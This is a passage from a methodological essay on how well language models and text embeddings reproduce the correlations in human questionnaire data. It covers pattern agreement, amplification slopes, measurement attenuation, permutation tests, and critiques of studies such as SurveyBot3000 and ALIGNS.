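| Knows only good from bad | 0.92 | 6 of 6 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 48% |

Adding 0.25 to every correlation leaves P and k at 1, even though lonely people now appear slightly more curious. Swapping the labels of two traits does not change the first-component share, because eigenvalues do not depend on how the variables are labeled.

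The model that only separates good traits from bad is more worrying. Its pattern agreement is 0.92 and its absolute error is the lowest in the table, yet its predictions don't distinguish strong relations from weak ones. When a list contains both positive and negative correlations, P depends mostly on whether the signs are right. A simple precaution is to score every trait in the same direction before comparing, for example by turning resilience into fragility and curiosity into lack of curiosity. All the human correlations then become positive. The good-or-bad model predicts 0.30 for every pair, so its P is undefined, while the model that multiplies by 1.4 still has a P of 1.

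Drew Westen and Robert Rosenthal proposed a similar index for psychological tests. It is the correlation between the correlations a theory predicts for a test and the ones researchers observe. *An Independent Psychometric Evaluation of the PROMS Measure of Music Perception Skills* calculated this index for a short test of musical hearing. It predicted correlations of 0.84 for measures that should be related to the test and 0 for those that should not, and the index came to 0.90. Because the paper predicted only two values, a high index shows little more than that related measures correlated with the test more strongly than unrelated ones did.

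### Two checks on the size of an error

An error of 0.12 may sound small, but the human correlations in the example have an average strength of only 0.30. That average is also the error of someone who predicts zero for every pair:

A₀ = (1/K) Σ|y|

Robinson reports 1 − A/A₀, the share of this error that a model eliminates, which is 60% in the example. A model that multiplied every correlation by more than 2 would have a negative score, meaning it did worse than assuming every correlation is zero, even though its pattern agreement was perfect. In one of Robinson's simulations of health survey data, the score was negative even though P was 0.77, because the error was 0.52, compared with 0.16 for predicting zero.

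To find out how much of an error is mere exaggeration, Robinson multiplies all of a model's correlations by whichever single number between 0 and 1 brings them closest to the human ones:

A_best = min over α of (1/K) Σ|αx − y|

In the example, α = 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71 removes the error. For the model that adds 0.25, the best multiplier only reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.18. For the model that mixes up two traits, the best multiplier is 0, which sets all its correlations to zero. In Robinson's health data, the best multiplier reduced the error from 0.52 to 0.10, so most of the error came from exaggeration. The remaining error was still 60% of the error from predicting zero for every correlation.

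Because α may be 0, the remaining error can never exceed A₀, so it looks small wherever human correlations are weak. The adjustment is also useful only for diagnosis, because finding the multiplier requires the human correlations, and anyone who has those does not need the model's.

### Entries that are not independent

An ordinary significance test for P assumes that the entries in a list are independent, but correlations from one matrix are not, because each variable appears in p − 1 of them. The correlations also constrain each other. For example, if anxiety correlates at 0.9 with both stress and loneliness, then stress and loneliness must correlate at 0.62 or more. The 171 correlations among 19 variables therefore contain much less evidence than 171 independent findings would.

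The usual remedy is the Mantel test, a permutation test. Melo, Garcia and colleagues (2016), in *EvolQG*, describe it for biologists who compare how body measurements vary together in different populations. The researcher shuffles the variables in one matrix, moving each variable's row and column together, then recomputes P, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a P at least as high as the real one. Four variables have only 24 possible orders, so even the perfect pattern in the example gets a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04.

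*From Five Dimensions to Many* instead shuffles the entries of the model's list 1,000 times. This breaks the links between entries that involve the same variable, so it probably makes chance agreement look rarer than it is. The agreement in that study was close enough that the Mantel test would probably have led to the same conclusion.

The Mantel test can also produce p-values that are too small. *Inferential Structure Determination of Chromosomes from Single-Cell Hi-C Data* cites work showing that this happens when shuffling rows and columns destroys an ordering within a matrix, such as a tendency for neighbouring points to resemble each other. Questionnaires with several closely related subscales might cause a similar problem.

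A model can get a tiny p-value without capturing much about how traits relate. Suppose there are ten good traits and ten bad ones, and the model can only tell good from bad. Random shuffling would reproduce its division of the traits about once in 92,000 attempts, so the model could easily pass the test. A tiny p-value is evidence that the agreement didn't arise by chance, but the reason for the agreement may still be uninteresting.

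### How much agreement the human data allow

Even a model with perfect knowledge would not get a perfect score, because human correlations are estimates. Part of the problem is measurement error. People misread questions, get bored, or answer on a bad day, and such errors make scores vary more without making two traits vary together. Charles Spearman's formula for this weakening, called *attenuation*, is

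observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If two traits truly correlate at 0.60 and the questionnaires have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.45. This calculation assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Method effects can raise the observed correlation.

Attenuation can also change the order of the correlations. Suppose anxiety truly correlates at −0.40 with resilience and at −0.45 with curiosity, but the reliability is 0.9 for anxiety and resilience and only 0.5 for curiosity. The observed correlations will be −0.36 and −0.30. A model that reported the true values would lose pattern agreement because it would rank the two correlations in the opposite order from the observed data.

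In the four-variable example, if every human questionnaire had a reliability of 0.71, the model's "exaggerated" correlations would equal the true ones. Whether the model made an error would then depend on its task. A simulation meant to replace a survey should reproduce the survey's noise. But to judge whether the model understands how the traits themselves are related, it makes more sense to compare its correlations with human correlations corrected for attenuation.

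*From Five Dimensions to Many* attributes its amplification slope to models leaving out the random noise in people's answers. Its average reliabilities are 0.87 for the models and 0.75 for the humans. If the true correlations were the same, this difference would make the models' correlations 0.87/0.75 = 1.16 times as strong. Reliability would explain the whole slope of 1.42 if the human figure were really about 0.61. That is possible, since the study used Cronbach's alpha, which does not capture how people's answers change from day to day. There is also an explanation that does not involve measurement error.

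Measured agreement also depends on sample size. The standard error of a correlation is roughly (1 − r²)/√(n − 1), or 0.09 for a correlation of 0.30 among 100 people. A model that predicted the population correlations exactly would still have a mean absolute error of about 0.07 against such a sample, and about 0.03 against 800 people. The effect on P depends on how much the correlations differ from one another. With 100 people, the same model would have an expected P of about 0.96 if the true correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32, as in the example, but only about 0.74 if their standard deviation were 0.10.

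Researchers can estimate this ceiling by randomly splitting the human sample in half, computing a matrix for each half, and correlating the two lists. If that correlation is h, the ceiling for the full sample is √(2h/(1 + h)), so an h of 0.80 gives a ceiling of 0.94. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* averaged such estimates over 100 random splits to judge how closely two groups' brain responses could be expected to match. When the model's matrix also comes from a limited sample, Melo and colleagues divide the observed agreement by the square root of the product of the two matrices' repeatabilities. A matrix's repeatability is the expected agreement between matrices computed from repeated samples of the same population.

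Neither correction deals with attenuation, the weakening of correlations by measurement error. Both halves of the sample answered the same imperfect questionnaires, so the same correlations are too weak in both halves, and the two sets still agree.

### Why best guesses exaggerate relations

A model with accurate information can still exaggerate correlations because it gives its best prediction for each person. Suppose it is given a person's scores on several inputs, such as age and a few personality traits, and predicts an outcome y from them by least squares. Let all the variables have a standard deviation of 1, let r be the correlation between y and one of the inputs, and let R be the *multiple correlation*, the correlation between y and its prediction ŷ.

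The prediction errors, y − ŷ, are uncorrelated with every input, because otherwise a different weight on that input would improve the predictions. So ŷ has the same covariance with the input as y does, namely r. But ŷ varies less than y, since it leaves out everything the inputs cannot predict. Its standard deviation is R instead of 1. Therefore

corr(input, ŷ) = r / R

an identity that also appears in *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients*. If R is 0.7, every correlation between an input and the predicted outcome is 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as strong as the real one. An input that correlates at 0.35 with people's actual scores correlates at 0.50 with the predictions. (The closeness to the reported slope of 1.42 means nothing, since 0.7 is an arbitrary choice.)

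With only one input, R equals the absolute value of r, and the prediction correlates with the input at 1 or −1. If a model predicts both loneliness and sleep quality from anxiety alone, each prediction is a straight-line function of anxiety, so the two predictions correlate with each other at 1 or −1, however weakly loneliness and sleep quality are related in real people.

Statisticians know the problem from filling gaps in datasets. In section 1.3 (*Ad-hoc solutions*) of his textbook on missing data, Stef van Buuren predicts missing ozone readings from the amount of sunlight. Ozone and sunlight correlate at 0.35 in the real readings and at 1 in the predicted ones, so filling in the missing 24% of ozone readings raises the correlation in the whole dataset to 0.39. The solution is to add random noise to each prediction, as large as the typical prediction error.

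But adding noise makes the individual predictions worse. In a simulation in section 2.6, *Imputation is not prediction*, van Buuren found that the typical distance between the filled-in values and the true ones was 0.73 for best guesses and 1.03 with noise. As with the always-yes model, the more accurate answers, here the best guesses, have the worse correlations. Training a model to predict each answer as accurately as possible may well encourage it to exaggerate correlations.

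For two outcomes predicted from several inputs, the correlation between the predictions is

corr(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = (ρ − c) / (R₁R₂)

where ρ is the real correlation between the outcomes and c is the covariance of the two prediction errors. If the errors are unrelated and both multiple correlations are 0.7, the predictions correlate about twice as strongly as the outcomes do. If the relation comes mainly from things the inputs do not capture, however, the predictions may correlate too weakly. Best guesses always exaggerate the relations between inputs and outcomes, and usually, but not always, those between outcomes.

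The effect can be large. In the earlier example of separate conversations, a description accounted for 20% of the variation in each of two traits, and the real correlation between the traits was −0.5. Suppose the description accounts for −0.15 of that correlation. A model that answers with as much variety as real people will produce a correlation of −0.15, while one that always gives its best guess will produce −0.15/0.2 = −0.75.

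Language models seem to behave more like the best guesser. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) described 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, two smaller models from 2025. Each description listed 31 attributes, from age and country to personal values. The models answered 15 questions as each respondent, one question per conversation. The attributes accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers on average, but for 70% of the variation in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini the same questions again, its answers varied 12% as much as people's answers do after accounting for the attributes.

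If the models had used the attributes exactly as a regression on human data would, these figures would make the correlations between attributes and answers about 1.9 times too strong. But the models relied more on personal values than the human data warrant, especially values close in meaning to the question, so they must have exaggerated some relations more than others.

The relations among the 15 answers were also too strong. Suchecki and Florès report a *participation ratio*, which estimates how many independent dimensions a set of answers has:

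participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. For a correlation matrix, the ratio depends only on the number of variables and the average squared correlation, so these figures can be turned back into a typical strength. That strength, the square root of the average squared correlation, is 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

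An amplification slope above 1 is therefore weak evidence for or against understanding, because ordinary regression also produces one without representing the concepts of anxiety or resilience. A fairer comparison would give a regression the same inputs, use it to make the best prediction for each person, and check whether the language model's correlations are closer to the human ones than the regression's are.

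## Predicting human correlations from the wording of questions

A model that estimates a correlation from the wording of two questions is less likely to exaggerate it than one that plays respondents. Best guesses about people usually make relations too strong, whereas best guesses about correlations fall too close to the average correlation. If a model minimises the squared error of its estimates, their spread is P times that of the human correlations, where P is the pattern agreement, so the amplification slope is k = P². For example, if P is 0.6, k is 0.36.

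The more serious worry is that the model only judges how similar the questions sound.

### From sentences to correlations

The usual tool is an *embedding*, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that a language model computes from a piece of text. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. Researchers measure the similarity of two embeddings, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

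cos(u, v) = Σuᵢvᵢ / √(Σuᵢ² · Σvᵢ²)

A correlation is a special case of a cosine, so both lie between −1 and 1. If we list 500 people's answers to one question, subtract the average answer from each, and do the same for another question, the cosine between the two lists is the correlation. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* that an embedding has the same format as such a list, with dimensions in place of people. Researchers can therefore fill a table with the cosines between the questions' embeddings and run a factor analysis on it as if it were a correlation matrix.

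Ordinary embeddings rarely produce negative cosines, even for opposites. In an example from *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales*, "I am the life of the party" has a cosine of 0.32 with "I make friends easily" and 0.35 with "I keep in the background". All three are short English sentences about someone's social life, and these shared features raise the cosine of every pair. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first for features that all the items share and the second for how outgoing the person is. An outgoing item at (3, 1) and a shy one at (3, −1) then have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

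Wulff and Mata predicted only the strength of each correlation between personality questionnaire items, not its sign. Pellert and colleagues instead subtract the average embedding of the whole questionnaire from each item. If half the items in the example are at (3, 1) and half at (3, −1), the average is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. On a 57-item questionnaire about personal values, this method accounted for 55% of the variation in how similar 19 values are in human data.

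Subtraction can also create negative relations where people show none. The adjusted embeddings always add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative cosines, even in a list of depressive symptoms that all correlate positively in patients. The method suits the values questionnaire better, because its underlying theory arranges values in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides.

### SurveyBot3000

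Hommel and Arslan trained a small open embedding model further so that it would give contradictory sentences a negative cosine. They used a public collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, labelled by whether one sentence contradicts the other. They kept the original model's cosine for each pair but made it negative for contradictions, then trained the model to reproduce these values. For example, the target for "The moon is shining" and "it is a sunny day" was −0.46 instead of the original 0.46.

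Next, they trained it on 74,339 pairs of survey items, together with the correlations between real people's answers, from public datasets with at least 300 respondents each. This was meant to correct another fault in the original model, which rated "I often feel blue" as almost as similar to "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" (0.26) as to "I feel that my life lacks direction" (0.28), apparently because of the word "often". The resulting model, SurveyBot3000, uses only text to make a prediction, but it has learned from people's answers to other questions.

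The study was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before Hommel and Arslan collected the data for the final test. That test used 246 items from published scales on personality, mental health, social life, work and attitudes. The researchers recruited 470 Americans and kept the answers of 387. The table gives the pattern agreement, P, between predicted and human values.

| | SurveyBot3000, pilot | SurveyBot3000, final test | Original model, final test |
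|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations between items | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Reliabilities of scales | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Correlations between scales | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The preregistered rules for excluding careless respondents would have left only 136 people, so the researchers relaxed them. The figure for items stayed between 0.57 and 0.59 under every rule they tried. The researchers had uploaded their predictions for items in advance, but not those for scales, because they had misunderstood each other.

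The typical error was almost the same for correlations between scales (0.16) as for correlations between items (0.17). Scales look much easier to predict because the human correlations between them were more spread out. Since P² is roughly 1 − (error/spread)², these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.29 for scales and 0.21 for items. Single items are noisy, and this attenuation pulls their correlations towards zero. If the scale correlations had been as narrowly spread as the item correlations, the same error of 0.16 would have given a P of only about 0.65.

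Spread also matters for the reliabilities. Published scales mostly have similar reliabilities, so Hommel and Arslan added 200 random sets of items to widen the spread. For the 57 real scales alone, P was 0.64.

SurveyBot3000 still had trouble predicting whether correlations were positive or negative. It predicted a positive correlation for 67% of item pairs, whereas 59% were positive in the human data. Its positive predictions had the wrong sign 19% of the time and its negative ones 16% of the time. It therefore predicted the wrong sign for almost a third of the negative correlations but only about 9% of the positive ones. Hommel and Arslan estimate that correcting every sign would raise the agreement for items by 0.11.

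Accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.75 among questions about work to 0.34 among questions about attitudes. Attitude items correlate only weakly with one another, so there was less variation to predict, and the model's typical error on them was about average. Hommel and Arslan write that a negative predicted correlation between two scales is about as precise as the result of a pilot survey of 80 people, and a positive one about as precise as the result of a survey of 20.

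### Psychiatric symptoms

Embeddings can predict human correlations well without this extra training when all the items are worded in the same direction. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* compared ten embedding models on a 42-item questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress, in which every item describes a symptom. Across the models, the cosine similarities between items correlated with the human correlations at 0.50 to 0.77. The model that Hommel and Arslan started from reached 0.67, twice its score on their mixed set of items.

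Kambeitz and colleagues (2025) studied established psychiatric questionnaires in four datasets of 1,099 to 39,755 respondents. The agreement between embeddings and human item correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.57. Training further models to predict the human correlations from the embeddings raised this range to 0.33 to 0.81. The embeddings also partly recovered how items group into symptoms. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) cites this work as evidence that text carries information about a questionnaire's structure as well as about single pairs of items.

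Some of the embeddings that Kambeitz and colleagues used represented sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a sentence sounds, and these were also related to the human correlations. A model might therefore partly predict those correlations by tracking how bad each symptom sounds, much like the imaginary model that only tells good traits from bad.

### Lay people and experts make the same predictions

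A pattern agreement of 0.6 or 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do at the same task. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) asked 254 lay people and 272 academics in psychology and related fields, from graduate students to professors, to estimate the correlations between pairs of items, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". Each person estimated about 30 of the 249 pairs. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two general models from 2024, estimated all of them, as did PersonalityMap, a specialised network trained on almost a million item pairs with known correlations.

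| | Average error of an individual or a single run | P of the median estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Academics | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 0.91 |

GPT-4o had a lower average error than 70% of the academics, and Claude 3 Opus had a lower one than 95%. But the median of the lay people's estimates for each pair gave a higher P than either general model. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models are better at estimating how strong such correlations usually are, while people, at least in groups, are better at telling which pairs are more strongly related. Individual lay people reached a P of only 0.68, so much of the crowd's success came from averaging out their errors.

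The groups hardly differed in how well they predicted the direction of correlations. An earlier version of the paper, *Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024), counts how often each median estimate correctly placed a correlation below −0.1, above 0.1 or in between. PersonalityMap was right on 203 of the 249 pairs, lay people on 196, academics on 193, Claude 3 Opus on 184 and GPT-4o on 183, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The earlier version also states that two of its authors created PersonalityMap.

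Lay people reached 0.88, which suggests that doing well doesn't require having studied correlation tables. Most people who can read the items have a lifetime of experience with other people and a command of English, and either might be enough.

### Do the correlations come from the questions?

In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) argue for a *semantic theory of survey response*, which holds that the correlations among many survey items follow largely from overlap in meaning. Anyone who agrees that today is Monday will agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, and we don't need a survey to know this. Similarly, someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job". If the theory is right, a model could reproduce the correlations by understanding the sentences, without knowing anything else about employees.

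The main evidence came from 1,649 employees of a financial company, who rated their immediate supervisors on a widely used leadership questionnaire. Two text algorithms, both much simpler than today's language models, calculated the similarity of every pair of items. One used patterns of word use in newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and the other used a lexical database. The similarities accounted for 79% of the variation in the correlations between the employees' answers, and for 86% when the researchers also included which scale each item belonged to. The employees answered in Norwegian while the algorithms worked on the English text, so the result did not depend on the employees reading the same words the algorithms analyzed.

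These percentages overstate how much the algorithms inferred from the wording. Neither algorithm could handle negation, so the researchers set the signs themselves. According to leadership theory, two passive styles of management are bad, so the researchers made the similarity negative whenever an item from one of those scales was paired with an item from another kind of scale. This rule correctly identified 255 of the 264 negative correlations.

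Much of the agreement may come from those signs. The questionnaire also asks about outcomes, such as how effective the supervisor's group is, and the predicted correlations with outcomes varied little among styles with the same sign. The prediction was −0.25 for both passive styles, whose real correlations were −0.19 and −0.36 on average. For the seven other styles, the predictions were between 0.42 and 0.48. Six of the real correlations were between 0.47 and 0.54, but the seventh was 0.16.

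With scale membership added as a predictor, the predicted average for each pair of scales matched the human average to two decimal places. Arnulf and colleagues present this as a striking success, but the match probably arose because the regression had a separate term for every pair of scales. Such a regression always reproduces those averages exactly, even if its other predictors are useless.

In two other workplace surveys, wording alone accounted for 53% and 47% of the variation. In a personality test that 5,332 business students took, it accounted for only 0.4%. Arnulf and colleagues had expected a poor result, because personality test writers often avoid near-synonymous items. Better embeddings have since made personality tests less of an exception. On a different personality test with 50 items, the larger OpenAI model in *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* reached a correlation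 of 0.67, or about 45% of the variation.

The theory has consequences for psychology as well as for language models. If items from two scales overlap in meaning, people may answer them alike even when the scales measure separate things. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) also raises this concern. Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon (2024), in *Measuring the menu, not the food*, go further and propose replacing Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks with "semantic networks". In their view, many supposed discoveries about how constructs are related reflect only how we talk about them.

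They illustrate the idea with a lawn. A text algorithm gives "The lawn is wet" a similarity of 0.80 with "It is raining", 0.73 with "It is snowing" and 0.44 with "The sun is shining". We could therefore use these scores to predict what people will report about their lawns without observing any lawns.

The example also shows one weakness in the argument. Rain does make lawns wet, and texts reflect this because the people who wrote them have seen lawns. Texts may likewise link worry with poor sleep because worried people sleep badly. A high similarity can come from a shared definition or from shared experience, and we cannot tell which from the similarity alone.

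Second, similarity can be a poor predictor of correlation. The same algorithm gives "It is raining" and "It is snowing" a similarity of 0.93, the highest in the example, although it seldom rains and snows at the same moment. It gives rain and sunshine a similarity of 0.43, but the real correlation is surely negative. A model with knowledge of weather would get these pairs right, so cases where similarity and experience disagree can distinguish knowledge of people from knowledge of language.

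### What wording leaves out

*Do societal concepts and experiences of psychopathology align?* looked for such disagreements in mental health, using a new questionnaire covering 71 kinds of psychological problem. The researchers grouped its items by the similarity of their embeddings, and separately by how 780 people answered them. The groupings from text matched 77% of the factors in the answers. The researchers attribute the 16 mismatches to the text grouping symptoms that look alike on the surface, while the answers reflect the psychological mechanisms behind them. A model that relied on embedding similarity would get the human structure wrong on those items.

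*Language or Syndrome?* examined the *general psychopathology factor*, a single dimension that researchers infer because psychiatric symptoms of all kinds tend to occur together. Embeddings of the questions produced much the same general factor and symptom clusters as the answers of 985 people, but the answers were more strongly related to participants' mental health histories.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the semantic theory, which holds that questionnaire answers tell us only about language. The wording is the same for everybody, so it cannot by itself distinguish someone who has been ill from someone who has not. But the correlations among the questions could still reflect only language. People could report their level of distress accurately and still answer related questions alike because the questions mean nearly the same thing.

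Wording also seems to be a poor guide to how well a question works. *semanticfa* (2026), which presents software for analysing questionnaires from their text, cites research on a large bank of English-language test items. In that research, how sharply an item separates stronger from weaker students was hard to predict from its text alone.

A more direct way to control for wording is to remove the similar items from the test. Ma and Powell (2025) did this in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, when they had GPT-4o predict people's attitudes from their other attitudes.

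### What the models may have read

A model can memorise which items go together without seeing published tables of correlations. If a website prints ten items under the heading "anxiety", the model can learn that they belong together without working out what any of them means.

The studies differ in how far they rule this out:

| Study | Questions | People's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hommel and Arslan, final test | Published scales | Newly collected |
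| Kambeitz and colleagues | Established questionnaires | Four large datasets |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Published inventory | Existing dataset |
| Arnulf and colleagues, 2014 | Published questionnaires | The researchers' own surveys |
| *Do societal concepts and experiences of psychopathology align?* | Newly written | Newly collected |

Hommel and Arslan call their test items "novel", meaning that SurveyBot3000 had not trained on them. But the original model might have seen them, as Zak Hussain argued in a peer review published with Vuorre's *Using large language models to predict relationships among survey scales and items* (2025). In response, the researchers searched the original model's training text to check whether leaked material explained the accuracy. Hussain also doubted that the predictions depended only on the items' meaning, because even small language models pick up other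 properties of sentences, such as how socially desirable they sound.

Schoenegger and colleagues couldn't find published correlations for their 249 pairs, but they acknowledge that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus may have trained on the underlying data. PersonalityMap had not trained on any of the items, but SurveyBot3000 had. SurveyBot3000 did about as well as PersonalityMap in a later comparison, though its score may reflect memorization.

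Of the older methods, the 2014 algorithms are the least likely to have relied on memorised correlations, because they used newspapers, press releases and a lexical database, which are unlikely to contain tables of correlations between questionnaire items. Memorisation therefore can't fully explain the agreement between text and answers, though it may still account for part of a newer model's advantage.

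New questions are a better safeguard if they are new in substance. In one study, GPT-4 wrote questionnaires based on a psychiatric manual and on astrology, and predicted the average answers and the correlations before anyone had answered the questions. According to IT Edge News' *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict human responses, study finds*, the predictions were accurate for both. Nobody could have published those correlations beforehand. But when the researchers gave GPT-4 an oven manual, it still produced items that resembled a personality test, as TechRadar reports in *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*. So the questions a model writes may be variations on ones it has read.

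The success with astrology also shows that predictable correlations don't prove the theory behind a questionnaire. People's answers to an astrological questionnaire can be related in an orderly way even though astrology is false.

### When the network itself comes from text

So far, the standard of comparison has been people's answers. In *ALIGNS*, Larsen, Yan and colleagues (2025) use a language model to build the standard. They present their system as a practical version of Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, covering more than 550,000 questions from psychology, medicine and social surveys. Kai Larsen also co-wrote the 2014 study.

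ALIGNS starts from Llama 3 8B, a small open language model. It was trained on groups of three questions, two that researchers had assigned to the same construct and one from a different construct. It learned to give the first two similar embeddings and the third a more distant one. The researchers then extracted the main dimensions of the embeddings, and another language model named and defined those dimensions. The network represents what questions mean and how researchers have labelled them, and it received no respondents' answers.

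Larsen and colleagues used it to judge two respected American questionnaires, the PROMIS scales for anxiety and depression. The average similarity was 0.75 among the anxiety items, 0.78 among the depression items and 0.68 between the two sets. "I felt indecisive", an anxiety item, had a similarity of 0.87 with "I had trouble making decisions", a depression item. When the researchers analysed only these 66 items, they found two factors, and most items loaded on the intended one. But in the larger network, most items from both scales loaded on a general dimension of emotional distress. Larsen and colleagues conclude that most of the anxiety scale "fails a test of nomological validity".

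That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Similar wording is a good reason to suspect that two scales overlap, but Cronbach and Meehl wanted to know whether anxious people differ from depressed people in ways that a theory predicts. That can be tested with data on sleep, sweating and response to treatment, but not with the wording of the scales. *When Respondents Are Scarce* similarly treats text as prior information about a questionnaire, not as evidence from respondents. PROMIS was not an independent test either, since the researchers had tuned this network's dimensions and cut-off points against it.

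Anxiety and depression may well overlap as much as ALIGNS implies. Larsen and colleagues cite estimates that at least 85% of people with either condition also have the other. But those estimates come from measuring people and do not depend on ALIGNS.

The circularity would be worse if researchers used such a network to test another language model. Suppose a model's simulated respondents give answers that make anxiety and depression look nearly identical, and ALIGNS also places the two close together. Both systems have learned from text in which people use the two words in similar ways, so they could agree and both be wrong about patients.

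## Predicting a person's other traits from a few known answers

Researchers can also give a model some of a real person's answers and ask it to predict the others. They repeat this for hundreds of people and compute correlations across them, as with ordinary survey data. The wording of the questions contains no information about how two people differ, so the model has to infer that from the known answers.

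Because those answers come from outside the model, their correlations with the predictions would also reveal reversed or shuffled answers.

### Nine questionnaires from twenty answers

*From Five Dimensions to Many* used data from 816 Chinese participants who had filled in questionnaires online during the Covid-19 pandemic. Each model received one person's answers to 20 questions about the *Big Five*, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). It received no other information about the person. It then role-played that person and answered every question on nine other questionnaires, which covered stress, coping, anxiety, self-compassion, resilience, intolerance of uncertainty, emotion regulation, risk perception and attitudes to the future.

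The researchers tested seven families of models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They correlated each Big Five trait with each predicted score and compared these correlations with those in the human data. For Gemini, R² was 0.92 (a pattern agreement of 0.96) and the amplification slope k was 1.42. For correlations among the predicted scores alone, R² was 0.91 and k was 1.41. Every other model also had a slope above 1.

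Gemini's slope barely changed when the researchers shuffled the 20 answers (1.41) or asked for each prediction separately (1.42). The second check matters more, because it prevents the model from making its later predictions fit its earlier ones.

A pattern agreement of 0.96 is high, but the list contains both positive and negative correlations, so a model can get much of the pattern right just by getting the directions right. For example, people high in neuroticism tend to be more stressed and less resilient. In the earlier example with four traits, a model that only distinguished good traits from bad reached 0.92. The study doesn't include such a baseline.

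The paper includes a baseline built on the wording of the questions. The researchers measured how similar each Big Five question was to each question on the other questionnaires, and used these similarities as fixed weights to predict people's scores. The researchers themselves reversed the predictions for negatively worded questions. This baseline had an R² of 0.52 and a slope of 0.99, which they interpret as a failure to exaggerate relations.

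That interpretation is mistaken, because k is the pattern agreement multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The baseline's R² of 0.52 means a pattern agreement of 0.72. Dividing its k of 0.99 by 0.72 shows that its correlations were about 1.4 times as spread out as the human ones, compared with about 1.5 times for Gemini. The wording baseline therefore exaggerated nearly as much as Gemini did, but it was much worse at identifying which relations were strong. The difference in pattern agreement, 0.72 against 0.96, is good evidence that Gemini used more than similar wording.

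### Do models exaggerate because they filter out noise?

The paper describes the models as "idealized" participants, whose answers lack the random errors that weaken human correlations. The researchers offer four pieces of evidence:

- The models' answers were more reliable than people's on 16 of 18 scales (0.87 against 0.75 on average).
- Among the 309 participants who never answered suspiciously fast, correlations were 1.08 times as strong as in the full sample.
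- When the researchers added more and more random noise to the predictions of a linear regression, its slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12.
- When they corrected the human correlations for measurement error, the language models' slopes clustered around 1.0.

As calculated earlier, this difference in reliability would make the correlation between two questionnaires only 1.16 times as strong. Removing all the error would make it 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as strong, which is still below 1.41.

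The shortfall is larger for correlations between the Big Five and the predicted scores. Both sets of correlations use people's own Big Five scores, with the same errors, so only the other measure can become more reliable. The expected increase is therefore the square root of the previous figure.

| | Among predicted scores | Between Big Five and predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability rises from 0.75 to 0.87 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
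| All measurement error disappears | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| Gemini's actual slope | 1.41 | 1.42 |

These figures use average reliabilities, and any human error that alpha misses would leave less to explain.

The paper's own correction closes more of the gap, but it corrects only the human side. It treats the models' answers as free of error, although their alpha was 0.87. It also removes the error in the Big Five scores from the human correlations but not from the models'. Correcting both sides would leave a slope of about 1.22 (1.41/1.16) among Gemini's predicted scores.

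The models' accuracy is stronger evidence against the noise explanation. If the models had predicted people's true scores, free of measurement error, their predictions would have correlated with people's measured scores at about √0.75 ≈ 0.87. For the five models with detailed results, the average correlation was between 0.37 and 0.44, so the predictions lacked much of the information in people's true scores as well as the random error.

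Much of what the predictions lacked was real variation between individuals. Two people can give the same 20 answers but differ in how stressed they are because one has just lost a job. A model given only those answers will have the same best guess for both. In a regression, the correlations between such guesses and the known answers are too strong by a factor of 1/R, where R is the multiple correlation.

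The regression in the noise experiment doesn't model participants' inattention, yet its slope of 1.55 was steeper than Gemini's. Adding noise to its predictions reduced the slope, but that would happen whatever had made the slope steep. The experiment therefore can't show whether a steep slope comes from filtered errors or from missing individual variation, and the researchers didn't run it on a language model.

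Higher reliability doesn't distinguish them either. When a model predicts ten answers about stress from the same 20 facts, the predictions rise and fall together more than a person's real answers do, because real answers also reflect circumstances that affect one question and not another. Alpha therefore goes up even if those circumstances are real. The result from the attentive participants does point to measurement error, but a rise from 1 to 1.08 is only about a fifth of the rise from 1 to 1.42.

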